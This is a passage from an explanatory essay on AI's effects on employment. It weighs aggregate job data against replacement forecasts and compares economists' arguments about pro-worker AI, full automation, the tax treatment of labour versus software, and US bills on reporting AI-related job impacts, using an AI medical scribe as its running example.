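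A delay could hide gains as well as losses. Companies can stop filling vacancies within a year, while new products and the jobs they bring usually take longer. Early totals might therefore look worse for workers than later ones, or better if companies are still learning how to do without staff.

### Which claims the totals contradict

The totals contradict claims that AI has already replaced workers on a massive scale. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Unemployment of 20% would mean about 34 million Americans out of work, while the entire gap in the Burning Glass research is 1.5 million jobs. Amodei's forecast could still come true, but nothing of that size has happened yet.

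More employers have also predicted workforce cuts from AI than have later reported them. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the next year's survey, 14% said it had done so, and two thirds reported little or no change. The surveys may not have reached the same companies, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many claims that AI would soon replace workers were too confident.

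Narrower replacement claims are compatible with the null results. Klarna and Salesforce could be right about their support teams, and employers could be right about every job cut they attributed to AI in 2026, without any visible change in total employment.

The totals are hard to reconcile with AI assistance already producing a boom in office employment. White-collar employment has fallen since April 2023, so AI could have added many jobs only if something else had removed even more. The Yale Budget Lab also found no sign that employment was growing faster in occupations where AI augments more of the work. The household survey is too imprecise to rule out a modest gain.

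Flat total employment is weak evidence that AI has replaced nobody, because companies that hire fewer people barely affect the total. National totals also can't show whether a particular product adds or removes jobs. They would look the same whether Artisan was right that its customers' sales teams grow or wrong about every customer.

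## Whether AI can be steered toward assisting workers

The employment records reflect AI as companies have built and used it so far. Some economists think developers, employers and governments could help workers more by favouring different products. Others doubt that anyone can tell in advance which products will help.

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Suppose a doctor sees 24 patients a day for 20 minutes each, including five minutes of writing. If checking the draft takes two minutes instead, an appointment takes 17. The doctor can then go home 72 minutes earlier, spend longer with each patient or see 28 patients a day. Some clinics also pay human scribes to sit in on appointments and type, and might stop employing them.

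### Copying what people can do

Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that machines that copy human abilities substitute for workers and weaken their bargaining power. He argues that tools that let people do things they could not do before keep them indispensable, so they can insist on a share of what they help to produce.

Brynjolfsson argues that an employer can't separate workers from what they know, and so has to keep paying and listening to them. Once software holds that knowledge, a company can own it. A government could still share out the income from a fully automated economy, but the recipients would have no leverage if the people in control changed their minds. He compares this with free trade, where economists expected the winners to compensate the losers, which mostly didn't happen.

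He thinks several groups are too keen on copying human abilities. Researchers like it because a human ability proves that the task is possible. Managers find it easier to automate one task and measure the saving than to redesign a business. Yet copying human abilities may be less valuable than extending them. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, he writes, they would have had plenty of leisure and pottery but nothing like modern health.

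An AI scribe copies an existing ability, so by his definition it automates. It threatens the human scribe's bargaining power but hardly the doctor's, which comes from diagnosing and treating patients. It might threaten the doctor's later, because a company that stores thousands of recorded appointments could train software on how doctors question patients and reach decisions, much as the support software learned from the best staff's chats.

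### Pro-worker AI

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson called for "pro-worker AI" in a 2023 policy memo and developed the idea in their 2026 paper. They define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Only technologies that create new tasks clearly meet this definition. Fibre-optic cabling, for example, gave electricians work that required new expertise.

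Of the examples Acemoglu and colleagues give, the closest to a scribe is a search tool that helps American patent examiners find earlier inventions similar to the one under review. They tentatively call it pro-worker because faster searches leave examiners more time for judgement and may let them make comparisons that were impractical before. If examiners only do the same work faster, the tool may just save labour.

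By this reasoning, the scribe is pro-worker if doctors use the 72 minutes for something new, such as following up patients between visits, but only saves labour if the clinic books four more appointments. The clinic makes that choice, and the software is the same in both cases. Acemoglu and colleagues face the same difficulty in comparing an AI assistant for cleaners with the app Amazon uses to manage delivery drivers. They guess that the technology differs little and that the real difference is whether the employer wants to support workers or control them.

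The paper gives several reasons why the market might neglect pro-worker tools. Managers may automate the work of well-paid staff to capture their pay, even if the company as a whole becomes less productive. Software companies have built their businesses around automation, and many AI researchers want machines that outperform people at everything. These reasons are plausible, but the paper describes the evidence that developers neglect such tools as anecdotal.

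Governments have the most influence in industries they fund. In 2023, public insurance covered $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care, so Acemoglu and colleagues suggest using payment rules to encourage AI that supports staff such as nurse practitioners. They cite a 2009 law whose incentives and penalties took electronic health records from about 10% of hospitals to nearly all of them in under a decade. The law shows that a government can spread a technology quickly, but it also suggests that the effects on workers are hard to foresee, since many doctors blame those records for the paperwork that AI scribes now relieve.

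### When automating one person's task helps another

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue that whether a designer intends AI to assist or replace workers is a poor predictor of who benefits. Software that replaces a rare skill can open a job to many people who lack that skill.

In their model, a job consists of two tasks, and only some workers have the skill for the first. Suppose a skilled worker spends an hour on each task and produces $100 of output, while unskilled workers can't do the job and earn $60 elsewhere. AI then takes over the skilled task. Anyone can now spend both hours on the second task, which would double output to $200, but splitting the tasks between a person and a machine loses 30% of that. The AI costs $28 of the remaining $140, leaving $112 for each worker if employers compete to hire them. If there are two unskilled workers for every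 skilled one, employment in the job triples.

The result depends on the AI's price. If its seller had no competitors and charged $80, the unskilled workers would be back at $60 and the seller would take their whole gain. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies might have that much market power.

Their main real-world example is taxi driving. London drivers used to spend three or four years learning the city's streets, until satellite navigation gave anyone with a phone the same knowledge. Drivers' wages fell, and millions of people could work for Uber and similar companies. Acemoglu and colleagues count about 289,000 American taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018, while their pay fell from 67% of the average to 55%. They decline to call the technology pro-worker. The two groups of economists agree about what happened but disagree about how to weigh new drivers'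 gains against existing drivers' losses. Driverless taxis may now replace the new drivers too.

Agrawal and colleagues also point out that computers and the internet counted as augmenting because they did things people could not, but they mostly benefited educated workers and widened inequality. The AI scribe could do the same, because it saves time for highly paid doctors and takes work from lower-paid scribes. Software that diagnoses illness would replace the doctor's core skill, but it might let some of America's 3 million registered nurses do work now reserved for about 760,000 physicians and surgeons. A rule that put assisting workers ahead of replacing them would favour the scribe and discourage the diagnostic software, although the diagnostic software might do more for the average health worker.

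Gans objects to the 2026 paper in *wtf is pro worker ai*, arguing that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a capability tends to lower its price. Schools also spread capabilities, and few people would call universal literacy anti-worker. He argues that economists should identify a market failure before proposing policies, and he sees no clear link between one and the policies that Acemoglu and colleagues propose. That seems right about some of their nine policies, such as building AI expertise in government, but too harsh about their proposal to tax labour and machines more equally.

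### Whether full automation will win anyway

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded the start-up Mechanize and want to automate all work, call the choice between assisting and replacing workers a "false choice". They expect AI to augment workers while its abilities are limited, and then to replace them because software that needs no person is more competitive.

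A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, but a company can build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once. Similarly, a doctor with an AI scribe can see 28 patients a day, while an AI doctor could see any number.

The founders argue that nobody can steer technology for long, and they point to inventions that several people made independently. Two inventors found the modern process for making aluminium in the same year, and lawyers for two inventors of the telephone filed papers on the same day. They add that governments failed to contain the printing press, industrial machinery and strong encryption. Human cloning is an apparent exception, which they attribute to how slowly its benefits would arrive.

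These examples are good evidence that somebody will build an AI doctor if it is possible, but much weaker evidence about who will be allowed to use it, who will pay for it and how soon it will replace people. The founders acknowledge that governments may delay or regulate a technology's use. A delay of 20 years would cover much of a doctor's career, even if it did not change the eventual outcome.

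Acemoglu and colleagues disagree with Mechanize mainly about reliability. They argue that software working alone must be nearly flawless, while an assistant can make mistakes and still be useful because an expert is there to catch them. That favours assistants in medicine today, but the advantage shrinks as AI makes fewer mistakes. If doctors almost never had to correct the scribe's drafts, clinics would eventually question whether spending two minutes checking each one was worthwhile.

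Mechanize has a commercial interest in its forecast, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. But the company is unusually open about its aims. *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), a New York Times column reprinted in The Star, describes technology executives who insisted for years that they were "augmenting" workers, and suggests that they were lying.

### Taxes on wages and on software

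The most concrete proposal for steering AI concerns tax. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the US taxes labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate for software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the decline came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of their purchases sooner.

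Suppose a worker would do a job for $70 after tax, and providing software for the same job costs $90. With a 30% tax on labour and a 5% tax on software, the employer would pay $100 for the worker or about $95 for the software, so it would buy the software even though the software costs more to provide. If software were taxed at 20%, as it was in 2000, it would cost the employer about $113 and the worker would keep the job. This example simplifies the real rules by applying both taxes to the whole price.

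The 2020 paper estimates that the best tax rates would be about 18% for labour and 27% for capital. Replacing the tax system of the 2010s with these rates would raise employment by 4%, or more than six million jobs in today's workforce. If other taxes had to stay the same, the best automation tax would be about 10%. Companies would then automate only where machines cut costs by more than that, and employment would rise by 1.1%. These estimates depend on how strongly taxes affect how much people work and save, which economists can measure only roughly.

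In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, a reply from the Tax Foundation, a think tank, Watson objects that companies already deduct wages in full when they pay them, so letting them deduct equipment immediately treats both the same. He also cites a study of 17 countries that found robots raised productivity and wages without reducing total hours, though low-skilled workers may have lost out.

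Watson is right that a clinic can deduct the fee for an AI scribe just as it deducts a human scribe's pay. But payroll tax and personal income tax apply only to the human's pay. Brynjolfsson similarly compares two companies that each earn a billion dollars, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both pay corporate tax, but only the first company and its employees also pay taxes on wages.

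American law has since moved in the direction Watson favoured. The immediate deduction in the 2017 reform began to shrink in 2023, but the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 made it permanent for equipment and much purchased software. The act also let companies deduct the cost of domestic research, including software development, in the year they pay it. So the tax rate on software is probably close to the 5% estimated for the years after 2017.

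Changing these rates would matter most when software is only slightly cheaper than the worker. If a human scribe costs a clinic $3,000 a month and the software $300, a 10% automation tax would not save the job. Tax officials would also have to decide whether software that assists the doctor but replaces the scribe counts as automation. Brynjolfsson acknowledges in a note that the distinction is hard to apply in practice, and he prefers broad incentives to rules about particular technologies.

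### What workers want automated

Another way to steer AI is to ask workers which tasks they want it to take over. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao and colleagues at Stanford, including Brynjolfsson, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations on 844 tasks. Workers rated how much they wanted an AI agent to take over their own tasks, and AI experts rated whether agents could do them.

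Workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks, even after the survey prompted them to consider losing their jobs or enjoying their work less. Their most common reason was to free time for more valuable work. But in 47 of the occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the AI.

The researchers then matched these tasks with the products of companies backed by Y Combinator, the start-up investor. About 41% of the matches involved tasks that workers had little wish to automate. Shao and colleagues present this as a mismatch, but the share may be lower than random choice would produce. If start-ups had chosen tasks from the list at random, about 54% of the matches would have involved unwanted ones, assuming the researchers used the same cutoff between wanted and unwanted tasks for both figures. The count also gives every product the same weight, regardless of how many people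 buy it.

A doctor would probably welcome software that writes notes, but a human scribe, whose whole job is writing notes, probably would not. The survey covered only people's own tasks, so it can't show whether the tools they want would eliminate someone else's job. It also dates from early 2025, and agents can now do many tasks that the experts rated as too hard at the time.

### Making employers report AI's effects

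Any policy meant to favour AI that assists workers would need better records of how AI affects their jobs. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report quarterly to the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they had left unfilled.

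The unfilled posts are the most valuable part, because New York's layoff notices don't include them and most of the decline in employment among young workers has come from reduced hiring. But employers would still have to decide what counts as "because of AI". A hospital whose doctors each see 28 patients instead of 24 might hire fewer doctors without linking the two. If its human scribes worked for an outside agency, the hospital could end the contract and have no layoffs of its own to report.

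The bill does not seem to have come to a vote. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) described a bipartisan pair of senators pressing for better figures in July. It also reported experts' view that the biggest change may be in people's tasks, which counts of layoffs and vacancies would not capture.

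Other bills would help people who lose work without trying to change the technology. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would tax large technology companies to pay for job training and a stronger safety net. This approach doesn't require predicting which products will replace workers, but it depends on the companies not using their growing power to escape the tax. Brynjolfsson thinks the winners from free trade broke their side of the bargain in much the same way.

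Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October 2026 that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The bill would help in a wave of mass layoffs but would do little for graduates who can't find a first job, because they generally can't claim unemployment benefits.
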